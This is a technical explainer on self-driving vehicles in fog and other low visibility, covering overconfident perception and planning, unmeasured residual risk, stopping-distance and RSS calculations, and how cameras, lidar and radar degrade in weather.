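# Self-driving vehicles in low visibility: overconfident decisions and unmeasured residual risk

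## What it means for a self-driving car to be overconfident in poor visibility

A self-driving vehicle is a car or truck in which software does some or all of the driving, using signals from cameras, radar (which uses radio waves) and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Fog, glare, dust, heavy rain, snow and darkness weaken those signals, and some sensors are affected more than others. Some human drivers don't slow down when they lose sight of the road in these conditions, and self-driving software can make the equivalent mistake.

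A self-driving car makes an overconfident decision when it takes an action that would be acceptably safe only if it could be more certain about the road than the evidence allows. For example, a car that holds 110 km/h when it can detect obstacles only 50 metres ahead is overconfident, because it needs more than 50 metres to stop. The road beyond is usually empty, so the danger goes unnoticed. Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains despite a system's safety measures. Unmeasured residual risk is the part that no model, test or monitor of the system has estimated. Poor visibility is likely to create unmeasured risk because the conditions are uncommon, vary widely, and impair the sensors needed to detect them.

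### From sensor to brake

Engineers usually describe driving software as a chain of stages. Perception software turns raw sensor signals into a list of objects, such as cars, pedestrians and lane lines. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering and brake pressure. Some newer systems use a single neural network to go from camera image to path, which makes the stages hard to tell apart from outside, but the network still has to do the same jobs.

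Uncertainty can arise or be lost at any stage of the driving system. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat 60 metres ahead in fog may appear in the camera image as a faint smudge, which the detector gives a score of 0.3 for "pedestrian". Many detectors pass on only objects that score above a cut-off, say 0.5, because otherwise the car would brake for shadows. The detector therefore discards both the smudge and its score. The planner receives the same list of objects it would receive on a clear day in an empty street, so it cannot distinguish an empty street from one where the detector missed a pedestrian.

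In a different design, each stage would pass its uncertainty to the next, which would have to use it. Perception could mark which stretches of road the sensors have confirmed as clear, prediction could widen the range of places a partly visible pedestrian might step, and the planner could slow the car until it had room to stop even in the bad cases.

A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object that the perception software does not report, like the pedestrian in the dark coat. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for a wisp of fog endangers whoever is behind it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA asks which software updates cut false braking in reduced visibility and whether they changed the rate of misses.

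### How far, and how sure

Visibility range is the distance, in metres, at which fog reduces a dark object's contrast against the background to a fixed threshold, either 2% or 5%. Contrast decays exponentially with distance in uniform fog, so a fog with a visibility range of 100 metres at the 5% threshold has one of about 130 metres at 2%. Visibility range describes the air, not any particular car. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of approval rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, uses the separate term "detection range" for the distance at which a system can reliably recognise an object and generate a control signal, with an allowance for ageing sensors. A camera's detection range for a grey van in fog may well be shorter than the visibility range, since software can need more than a barely perceptible contrast.

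A self-driving car's uncertainty about its surroundings can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the observation itself. If fog reduces the contrast of a cyclist 80 metres away to below the sensor's noise level, the cyclist is effectively absent from the image, and more training cannot recover the missing information. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A network trained mostly on images from clear days may misread a usable image of a foggy street, with soft edges and haloes around the lamps, because its training included few similar images. Training on more foggy images would help. Until then, the network's confidence scores are a poor guide to its epistemic uncertainty in fog, because they are a product of the same training.

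A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the objects it reports with 80% confidence should be real. If it reports 100 objects in fog with 80% confidence and only 60 are real, it is overconfident in fog, even if its average over a mostly sunny year looks fine. Calibration is also usually calculated only from the objects a detector reports, so it doesn't account for a pedestrian the detector missed entirely.

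### Who is supposed to catch the error

"Self-driving" is an imprecise term, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines Levels 0 to 5, lists it as deprecated. The levels classify systems by how driving is divided between the human and the system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when the system cannot go on | Permitted conditions |
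|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE International bases a car's automation level on the roles its designers intended for the human and the machine, so a Level 4 car does not necessarily detect a van in fog any better than a Level 2 car does.

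In fog, the most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 4. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must supervise it and stay ready to take over. If the camera misses the stopped van, the driver is supposed to see it, which works only if the driver is looking and can see further than the camera. UNECE acknowledges that such systems may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions. It also warns that as a system improves, drivers trust it more and tend to supervise it less closely. Driver monitoring can check the driver's hands and eyes, but UNECE says it cannot yet directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered.

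A Level 4 driverless system drives within its permitted conditions with no human responsible for supervising it, so everyone on board is a passenger. Some fleets add remote assistants, whom SAE International defines as people who send information or advice when the car meets a situation it cannot manage. This arrangement suits an overconfident car poorly, because the car may never detect that it needs advice. A Level 3 system also watches the road itself, but it can ask a person to take over and has to keep driving for only several seconds after the request.

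Those permitted conditions are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the developer designed the system. A robotaxi's domain might include city streets in rain and exclude fog with a visibility range below 150 metres at the 5% threshold. Applying that limit requires measuring the fog on the road. SAE International notes that weather can change rapidly during a drive and leaves it to the driving system, at Level 3 and above, to determine when the change calls for a fallback, so how well a weather limit protects people depends on how well the system can judge the weather.

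Degradation detection is software that checks whether the sensors are still working well enough and, if they are not, warns the driver, slows the car or hands over control. In fog, it might track the loss of contrast in the camera image. It can miss the fog or detect it too late for anyone to act. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarises an investigation into Tesla crashes, describes both problems. NHTSA counts visibility as reduced only when the vehicle cannot clear the condition, and notes that wipers and headlights may be enough to deal with general rain and darkness.

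When the system cannot continue safely, it seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. SAE International's definition allows the car to stop within its current travel path, though most people would picture it parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has called the term ambiguous. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a similarly broad proposal from UN drafters, in which the possible end states range from a stop in lane to the nearest parking spot. In thick fog, a stop in lane puts a stationary car where the next driver cannot see it. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the system could achieve at the time, which may still be high.

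### What risk is left over

An older family of standards, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a dead camera. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", to cover systems that work as designed in situations where that is not enough, such as a working camera pointed into fog. ISO starts from the view that any driver, human or machine, has to work with an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth".

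The standard traces harm through a sequence of causes. It begins with a triggering condition, a circumstance such as low sun or a fog bank that turns an existing limit of the system into hazardous behaviour without any component breaking. For example, a detector may be prone to missing grey vehicles at low contrast. In a fog bank its output goes wrong, and if nothing else in the system compensates, the car holds its speed. This causes harm only if there is a grey van in the lane and nobody regains control in time, so the same weakness goes unnoticed on a day without the van.

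ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It requires the absence of unreasonable risk, which is risk that would be unacceptable in the context by society's moral standards. Turning that definition into a number is a separate problem for developers. To organise the search for remaining risk, the standard divides driving scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the resulting classes by number; the examples below are illustrations.

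| Area | Scenario class | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Light mist on a test route, where the car slows and stops in time |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Low sun behind a traffic light, which testers have seen blind the camera |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Dust blowing across a road at dusk with a pale trailer stopped inside it, a combination nobody has tried |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An untested mix of drizzle and street lighting that the car would handle well |

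The standard aims to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios (Area 2) and unknown ones (Area 3). Developers can deal with a known hazard by improving the system or by forbidding it to drive in those conditions, but they must first find an unknown one. The standard has them evaluate the residual risk from the two kinds of scenario separately. For unknown scenarios, they must judge whether the chance of meeting one is small enough. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but provides no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur.

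Unmeasured residual risk can lie outside Area 3, because a known hazard can still be unmeasured. Every developer knows that fog is dangerous, but a company can still have no figure for how often its cars will come upon a stopped vehicle inside a fog bank. A crash rate for fog needs exposure, the distance or time driven in fog, as its denominator, and often nobody has recorded exposure by weather. Even NHTSA, in its letter to Tesla, requests monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility.

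### Three failures under one word

ISO 21448's definitions mention overconfidence once, to describe people who misuse a system because they think too highly of it. When people apply the word to the driving system itself, they can mean three different things.

A self-driving car's perception system may report too much certainty. For example, a detector might assign 80% confidence to detections that are right only 60% of the time, or report open road when it has merely failed to detect anything. Even a cautious planner will then base its decisions on wrong estimates.

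The planner may also fail to use an accurate estimate of uncertainty from the perception system. Suppose the planner receives a detection of a smudge in the fog, with an accurate probability of 0.3 that it is a pedestrian, but its rules respond only to confirmed objects. The car keeps its speed. Better calibration would not protect the pedestrian in this case, because the estimate was already accurate and the planner did not use it.

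Finally, a developer may believe the whole system is safer than the tests show, perhaps because most of the test mileage was in good weather. No confidence score inside the car will reveal this. NHTSA has asked Tesla to confirm or correct public statements including Elon Musk's reply, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", to a post about the system struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. FSD (Full Self-Driving) is Tesla's driver assistance system. A social media post is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed, but drivers read such posts, and a Level 2 system depends on its human supervisor as a safeguard.

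These failures can occur separately. A badly calibrated detector does less harm in a car that always drives slowly in fog, and a car that is well built from sensor to brake can still fail if its owner sends it out in weather it has never encountered. Even a careful study of detector calibration therefore cannot establish whether the car slows down.

### Who is in danger

The clearest case is a rear-end crash, in which the car fails to detect a slower or stopped vehicle and hits it with little or no braking, endangering the people in both vehicles. NHTSA describes this pattern in some of the Tesla crashes. Pedestrians and cyclists have no vehicle body to protect them, are smaller targets for the sensors, and never agreed to rely on the system. Unlike the supervising driver of a Level 2 car, a robotaxi passenger has no brake pedal to use if the system fails.

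Excess caution can also hurt people, such as when a car stops in a live lane and the traffic behind it is driving through the same fog. The records may not capture this well. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting annex, noted that the text neither required a report when a car reached its stopped state in an unsafe place nor defined an unsafe place.

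Researchers and regulators have studied the problem in several ways. Theorists calculate how fast a car may go for a given distance of clear view. Engineers measure what cameras, lidar and radar return in fog and rain, test whether a network's confidence falls as the image gets worse, and run simulated cars through bad weather to find out whether they slow down. Psychologists study how well drivers take over when the system cannot see. Evidence from public roads comes from a federal defect investigation and the record of the driverless fleets, and developers use their own statistics to argue that a system is ready for release. Researchers can simulate any number of crashes, but real ones are few, and the data seldom include how much driving was done in the same conditions.

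## Theory: safe speed, unseen objects and the risk a planner leaves out

In fog, a car can avoid a stationary object only if it can stop within the distance at which it detects the object. The top speed that meets this condition follows from basic mechanics, as do the consequences of misjudging visibility.

### Stopping within sight

Suppose a stationary object comes into view V metres ahead of a car travelling at v metres per second. For a reaction time of τ seconds, while the software registers the object and the brakes build up pressure, the car keeps its speed and covers vτ metres. It then slows at a constant rate a. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2a metres. The car stops in time if

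vτ + v²/2a ≤ V

and the highest speed that meets this condition is

v = √(a²τ² + 2aV) − aτ

V is the car's detection range for that object, not the visibility range of the fog.

With a reaction time of 1 second, braking at 4 m/s² and a V of 50 metres, the highest safe speed is 16.4 m/s, or about 59 km/h. A car doing 90 km/h (25 m/s) needs 25 metres to react and another 78 to brake, about 103 metres in all. It has 25 metres left when it starts to brake, so it hits the object at about 74 km/h.

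The answer depends heavily on grip. The hardest possible braking is roughly the friction coefficient between tyre and road multiplied by the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, use coefficients of 0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for snow in their driving simulator, which correspond to about 8, 4 and 2 m/s². With a 1-second reaction time, the rule gives these top speeds:

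| Braking | V = 25 m | V = 50 m | V = 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (dry) | 49 km/h | 77 km/h | 118 km/h |
| 4 m/s² (wet) | 39 km/h | 59 km/h | 88 km/h |
| 2 m/s² (snow) | 30 km/h | 44 km/h | 65 km/h |

A car that assumes it can brake at 4 m/s² but manages only 2 m/s² will hit an object 50 metres ahead at about 42 km/h, even if it kept to the speed limit it had calculated. Grip is hard to know in advance. Yang and colleagues point out that software which infers friction from the car's motion can only measure the surface already under the wheels.

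Overestimating V is just as harmful. If the software drives at the highest speed its estimate allows, the car hits the object at √(2a × overestimate), provided that braking begins before the car reaches the object. At 4 m/s², an overestimate of 10 metres means an impact at 32 km/h, and one of 20 metres means 46 km/h. The impact speed does not depend on the true value of V, so a 10-metre overestimate leads to the same impact speed in thin fog as in thick fog.

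The rule assumes a stationary object. When two cars approach each other on a single-track road, both have to stop within the same visible distance V. If they brake equally well, each can use only half of it. With 50 metres of visibility on a wet road, this lowers the highest safe speed from 59 to 39 km/h.

### What "nothing detected" is worth

The stopping rule treats V as a sharp edge, with everything nearer in plain view. Real detectors miss some objects at every distance, so a planner also needs to know how likely it is that an object lies ahead when the detector has reported none. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

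risk after "nothing detected" = pm / (pm + (1 − p)s)

Here p is the chance that an object is present before the detector's output is considered, m is the miss rate (the share of objects that the detector fails to report), and s is the chance that the detector reports nothing when the road is empty. False alarms are rare enough in this example to set s to 1.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an object on the next stretch of road. In clear weather the detector misses 1% of objects, so after "nothing detected" the risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. In fog it misses 60%, so the same output lowers the risk only to about 60 in 100,000. If the detector missed every object, "nothing detected" would not change the risk.

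A planner that keeps using the clear-weather miss rate in fog will underestimate the risk by a factor of 60. The difference is unmeasured residual risk, because nothing in the software represents it. The error grows if fog also makes obstacles more common, as when traffic queues behind a crash. If the chance of an object is 1 in 200, the true risk after "nothing detected" is about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the planner's figure.

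### How a threshold hides doubt

When a detector discards everything that scores below its threshold, the planner receives the same output for a faint shape as for an empty road. An example with invented numbers shows how this distorts the planner's estimate of risk. As before, the chance of an object is 1 in 1,000 and the detector misses 60% of objects in fog. Of every 100 real objects, 40 score above the threshold, 45 leave a faint trace that scores below it, and 15 leave almost nothing. An empty road produces a faint trace 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an object is present is about 4 in 100 when there is a faint trace and about 1.5 in 10,000 when the image is blank. A planner that receives only "nothing detected" has to use the average for both, 6 in 10,000. It will drive too fast towards the faint trace, where the risk is about 70 times higher than that average, and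 more slowly than it needs to when the image is blank.

Similar losses can occur later in the chain. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) divide a robot's surroundings into grid cells. They estimate the chance that each cell is safe as the share of its sensor points that the software has labelled safe, and the robot may drive in cells that score above a cut-off. A cell with one safe point out of one therefore scores the same as a cell with a thousand out of a thousand, so fog that thins out the sensor returns would remove most of the evidence for a score without changing it.

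The harm from the extra false alarms that a lower threshold produces depends on the setting. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems (2022)*, which studies software that detects other aircraft in camera images, assumes that false alarms reduce efficiency but do not affect collision risk. That assumption would not hold on a motorway. A planner that received the score itself could slow slightly for a low score and brake hard only for a high one.

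### Why more frames may not help

A camera takes many frames per second, which could reduce the risk of missing an object if each frame is an independent try. A detector that misses 60% of objects in a single frame would then miss an object ten times in a row only about 0.6% of the time. Ten frames with no detection would lower the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 6 in a million.

But successive frames show nearly the same scene. A grey van that is too faint to detect now will usually be too faint a tenth of a second later. Suppose that in this fog the detector never finds 58% of objects, because of their colour or shape, and misses the other 42% in only one frame out of 20. The miss rate in a single frame is still 60%, but 58% of objects remain undetected after ten frames. A planner that multiplied the single-frame miss rates together as if they were independent would underestimate the risk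 about a hundredfold, even though it started from the correct miss rate for fog.

Software that tracks objects over time can tolerate short gaps in detection. In the stopped-car scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving (2025)*, the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 60% chance of a miss, a run of 14 would happen about 8 times in 10,000, but if misses persisted from one frame to the next, such a run would be nearly as common as a single miss.

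*The missing link (2021)*, on safety arguments for perception software, defines hazardous errors as patterns over a drive, such as missed objects within 20 metres of the car, instead of counting wrong frames. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles (2020)*, the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Detectors are usually scored on their accuracy over a large set of separate images, which reveals little about how long these gaps last.

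Ravichandran and colleagues account for this persistence in their safety guarantee. They set aside part of the allowed risk for situations in which the software cannot detect the hazard at all, and assume a deliberately pessimistic detection rate for all other situations. The method is sensible, but choosing how much risk to set aside requires knowing how often detection is impossible.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

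The best-known formal theory of safe driving decisions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules meant to capture the legal duty of reasonable care. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driver assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They accept that no car can rule out every crash, since another driver can always hit it, so they aim for a car that never causes one.

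The central rule sets a minimum gap between a car and the one in front. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably could, while the rear car accelerates for the whole of its response time and then brakes at a rate it can guarantee:

minimum gap = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

Here, v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a_acc is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking it guarantees, and b_f is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must respond within ρ seconds by braking at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate during the response time, the formula reduces to the stopping rule above.

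Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_f or rolls backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof for same-lane driving with a theorem prover, software that checks each logical step, and also proved that the rule is optimal within its model. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study funded by Intel, found a flaw in the formula. The formula compares only the positions in which the two cars come to rest, so when the rear car has much better brakes, the distance it gives can be short enough for the cars to collide partway through braking. The study added a term to cover this case.

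By their figures, the minimum gap between two cars at 90 km/h, with a response time of half a second, is about 40 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g (0.6 times the acceleration due to gravity) and the front car at no more than 1 g. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, the minimum gap is 695 metres.

The 40-metre gap is shorter than the rear car's own stopping distance of about 72 metres because the formula assumes the front car also needs some distance to stop. That is reasonable in ordinary traffic, but in fog the front car may hit a stopped lorry and stop almost at once, which breaks the assumption about b_f. Koopman and colleagues list a similar case, in which the front car hits a fallen boulder. A car can therefore keep the full RSS gap to the tail lights it sees and still be unable to stop in time for a pile-up.

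### What the proof assumes about perception

The gap formula applies only to cars that the software has detected. For a missed car there is no v_f and no measured gap, so the formula produces no constraint. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach (2020)* concludes that, if a car follows RSS and the model's assumptions hold, only sensing failures can lead to a safety incident. It adds that missing an object may be fatal if the car needed to brake for it, but makes no difference if the object is 50 metres off the side of the road. This distinction is useful for sorting errors, but it still gives the planner no constraint for a car that the software fails to detect in fog.

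Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception errors separately. They propose three subsystems built on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and the chance of any two missing it together is at most c times the product of their separate chances, then the vote misses a danger with probability at most 3cp². If p is 1 in 100,000 per hour and the subsystems fail independently, so that c is 1, the result is 3 in 10 billion per hour. This meets their target of less than one accident from a sensing mistake per billion hours.

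Fog can invalidate this calculation. Suppose one hour in 1,000 is foggy, and each subsystem misses a danger once per 100 foggy hours and never in clear weather. Each still has an overall miss rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour. Even if their errors are independent within the fog, two given subsystems now miss the same danger once in 10 million hours, so c is 1,000. The bound rises to 3 in 10 million, about 300 times the target. A shared cause such as fog is enough to make the errors dependent, and miss rates averaged over all weather do not reveal that dependence.

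Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend near-independence by arguing that sensors fail in different ways. Radar copes well with bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects, whereas lidar may report "ghosts", false objects caused by reflections from airborne particles. They also expect heavy fog to slow the car automatically, because the affected sensors will classify high speed as dangerous. That holds only for a sensor whose output becomes more cautious in fog. A camera that misses objects and reports an empty road makes high speed seem safe, and under a majority vote of three subsystems, one cautious subsystem cannot slow the car by itself.

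Other researchers have tried to include perception errors in the theory. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (2022)*, an introduction to the logic of RSS, mentions rules that tolerate measurement errors, the use of a network's confidence scores, and checks for disagreement between sensors. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving (2021)* describes a version of RSS in which the planner considers every state of the world consistent with the perception system's stated confidence. That confidence is then a lower bound on the probability that the chosen action is safe, so the guarantee depends on how well the confidence is calibrated. The review also covers a related measure of how much harm a perception error could cause, which accounted for uncertainty about what kind of road user an object was. Uncertainty about whether an object existed, which is often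 what matters in fog, was left to future work.

Monitoring software can also fail to catch missed objects. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach (2021)* presents a simple monitor for errors in the position and speed of detected objects, and notes that checking for missed objects requires a redundant source of sensor data. If fog hides an object from both sources, the detector and the monitor will both miss it.

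Yang and colleagues take a more direct approach by adding a visibility margin to the RSS gap. Their software classifies the weather, time of day and lighting from a camera image, combines them into a visibility score between 0 and 1, and lengthens the gap as the score falls. This helps when the car has detected the vehicle ahead but may have misjudged its position. But when the car has detected no vehicle, the controller assumes a large default gap and aims for its normal cruising speed. The margin therefore has no effect when the car fails to detect a van, and nothing else in the gap rule makes the car slow down to match what it can see.

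### Planning for objects that may be there

A planner can treat unseen road as possibly occupied. RSS has such a rule for hidden areas, such as the space behind a parked bus, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include limited sensor range among the reasons an object may be hidden. The car must assume that any hidden position could contain a vehicle at any speed, except where that would be unreasonable. For example, it need not allow for vehicles moving outside set speed limits, which include a minimum as well as a maximum. The minimum may be important in fog, because if a regulator set it above zero for motorway lanes, a car could follow the rule and still ignore the possibility of a stationary vehicle ahead.

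Worst-case planning uses reachable sets, which contain every position that a road user could occupy at a given moment, within limits on speed and acceleration. The planner starts with all the places where a vehicle could be hidden, expands them to include everywhere it could move in the next few seconds, and accepts a plan only if the car could still brake to a stop without entering the expanded area.

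*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) combines this test with a more optimistic forecast. Its planner considers only routes that keep a safe way to stop if something emerges from hiding, then picks the smoothest and fastest of them on the assumption that nothing will. In the paper's simulation, a car drives over a crest where its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. With the paper's values for braking (5 m/s²) and delay (0.2 seconds), the stopping rule gives a maximum speed of about 41 km/h at the crest, compared with a target speed of 54 km/h. The planner slowed down before the crest, whereas one that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop in time.

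A crest is easier to plan for than fog, because a map can give the planner the car's sight distance in advance. Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight. The method fails if the car misses a vehicle, because the planner then treats the road as clear and removes a real vehicle from the set of possible ones. They suggest shrinking the assumed field of view by a margin, and add that the guarantee would hold only if the enlarged hidden area contained everything the car might have missed.

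Probabilistic planning estimates how likely an unseen object is to be present, instead of considering only whether one could be. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a design that carries the uncertainty from perception through prediction to the controls and keeps the probability of a collision below a chosen limit. *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (2021) combines the two approaches. Its planner places virtual vehicles at the limit of the car's view, calculates the probability that a planned path leaves the region known to be safe, and accepts the path if this residual risk stays below a maximum that the designer sets.

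Using a probability lets the planner distinguish a quiet country lane from the approach to a busy junction, which worst-case planning treats alike. But it also exposes the planner to the 60-fold error described earlier. Suppose the designer sets the maximum risk at 1 in 10,000 per stretch of road. Using the clear-weather miss rate, the planner calculates a risk of 1 in 100,000 and keeps its speed. The true risk is 6 in 10,000, six times the limit, so the decision is overconfident even though the software calculated correctly and enforced the limit.

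### Would cautious cars stop the traffic?

Critics of worst-case planning object that a car cannot drive if it prepares for every possible hazard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say of their own formula that if the car assumes the vehicle in front might stop instantly, it has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. Koopman and colleagues add that if every parked car were certain to hide a child about to run out, "we'd have gridlock 24 hours a day". They also doubt that other road users would put up with kilometre-long gaps, suited to an icy hill, on a warm summer day.

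Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that braking hard at high speed for an object that isn't there risks a rear-end collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems (2021)* explains that false alarms also reduce trust, and gives the example of an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, which pilots came to trust only because its designers kept false alarms very rare. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the alternative. Lift doors can reopen for no reason because people can nearly always take the stairs, but a car on a foggy motorway has no such easy alternative.

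*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles (2023)* proposes triggering a safety manoeuvre only when a lower bound on the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. This avoids needless braking, but the car also keeps driving when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is in fog.

How much rear-end risk caution adds depends on how the car slows down. Suppose it drops to 59 km/h in fog with 50 metres of sight, and a driver comes up behind at 90 km/h with the same view, a 1-second reaction time and braking of 4 m/s². The follower needs to lose only 31 km/h and closes the gap by about 18 metres while doing so. Even with a 2-second reaction time, the follower would have enough room. If the first car had stopped in the lane, the same driver would hit it at 74 km/h. The objection is therefore much stronger against sudden braking and stops in live lanes than against an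 early, moderate reduction in speed. Both kinds of slowing appear in Nyberg and colleagues' simulation, where a planner with a safety check added at the end applied emergency braking at the crest whether or not a vehicle was there, while their own planner had already slowed down.

Defenders of formal rules have other replies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values for assumptions such as how hard the car in front might brake, and allow different values for wet or icy roads. Mobileye's *Vision Zero (2019)* argues for preventive braking in specific dangerous situations, so that cars don't have to slow down everywhere.

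Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as dry, flat motorway or icy hills. Each has its own worst case, for which a proof gives the safe gap, and the car switches between domains as conditions change. Prior expectations can trigger a switch before the sensors confirm anything, so the car can plan for ice when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, or for a child when a ball rolls into the street. Koopman and colleagues reject running probabilities through the RSS formula because it would weaken the proof, and they say that picking a "worst" value that is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem".

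Koopman and colleagues' scheme would allow slow driving in fog without imposing it on a clear day, which answers the gridlock objection. All the uncertainty then lies in determining which small domain the car is in. They accept this and require that the car can tell the domains apart with little doubt. Fog makes that requirement harder to meet, because the car has to judge visibility with the sensors that the fog has impaired.

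### The numbers that theory cannot supply

The miss rates of 1% and 60% used above are invented. A usable miss rate has to be specific to the object, distance, weather and light, and must include a record of how long the misses last and how often different sensors miss the same object. Theory can show that these quantities matter and how an error in each one affects the final decision, but their values have to be measured.

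Worst-case planning also depends on a miss rate, although none appears in the stopping rule or the reachable sets. It enters through V, the distance within which the detector rarely fails. Somebody has to decide how rarely, then count the failures in that kind of fog. V also differs between objects. On a wet road, a car that reliably detects vans at 50 metres can drive at 59 km/h and still stop for them. If it detects a pedestrian in dark clothing only at 25 metres, that speed is 20 km/h too high.

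## Measurements of cameras, lidar and radar in bad weather

A car's safe speed in fog depends on how far away it can detect an obstacle and how often it misses obstacles within that distance. Weather affects both, and its effects differ between cameras, lidar and radar because they use different wavelengths. Engineers have measured these effects by blowing artificial fog in front of sensors, driving through real snow, and adding simulated fog to clear images.

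### How weather affects a camera

In fog, water droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere towards it. Koschmieder's law gives the brightness I that a pixel records:

I = Jt + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βz)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, z is the distance to the object, and β, the extinction coefficient, measures how dense the fog is. t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. As z grows, t shrinks towards zero and every pixel approaches the same grey, A.

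Visibility range follows from this formula. A black object has a J of 0, so its pixel has brightness A(1 − t), while the fog behind it has brightness A. The contrast between them, as a share of A, is t. It falls to 5% at a distance of ln 20/β, or about 3.0/β, which *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) uses as the visibility range. It falls to 2% at ln 50/β, or about 3.9/β. If a developer sets a visibility limit of 100 metres using the 5% threshold but the car's instrument uses 2%, the car will keep driving in fog up to 30% denser than the developer intended.

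In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, defined as the distance at which a black object's contrast falls to 5%, a black car keeps 22% of its contrast at 25 metres and 0.25% at 100 metres. An ordinary digital image has 256 levels of brightness, so a contrast of 0.25% is less than one level, and no software can find the car in that image.

Low sun can saturate a camera's pixels with more light than they can record, leaving a patch of the image uniformly white whatever is behind it. Light that scatters inside the lens also lowers contrast elsewhere in the image. Eran Ofir, who runs the driving-software company Imagry, told Smart Cities Dive that low winter sun can blind cameras, but this was a remark about a competitor, the robotaxi company Waymo, and not a measurement. The main datasets described below have no category for glare or dust, so they give no figures for either.

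In darkness a camera collects fewer photons, especially beyond the range of the headlights. Because photons arrive at random, the measured brightness of a patch of road varies from frame to frame, by about 1% when a pixel receives 10,000 photons and about 10% when it receives 100. A 10% variation is enough to hide a dark coat against dark tarmac.

Water and dirt can also settle on the camera. Waymo (2022) lists droplets, dirt and ice on sensor surfaces among the effects of weather, and Waymo (2021) describes fog thick enough to leave droplets on the optical sensors. A drop that stays on the lens blocks the same part of every frame, so it can cause the long runs of missed detections that matter most for safety.

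### Camera detectors at three fog densities

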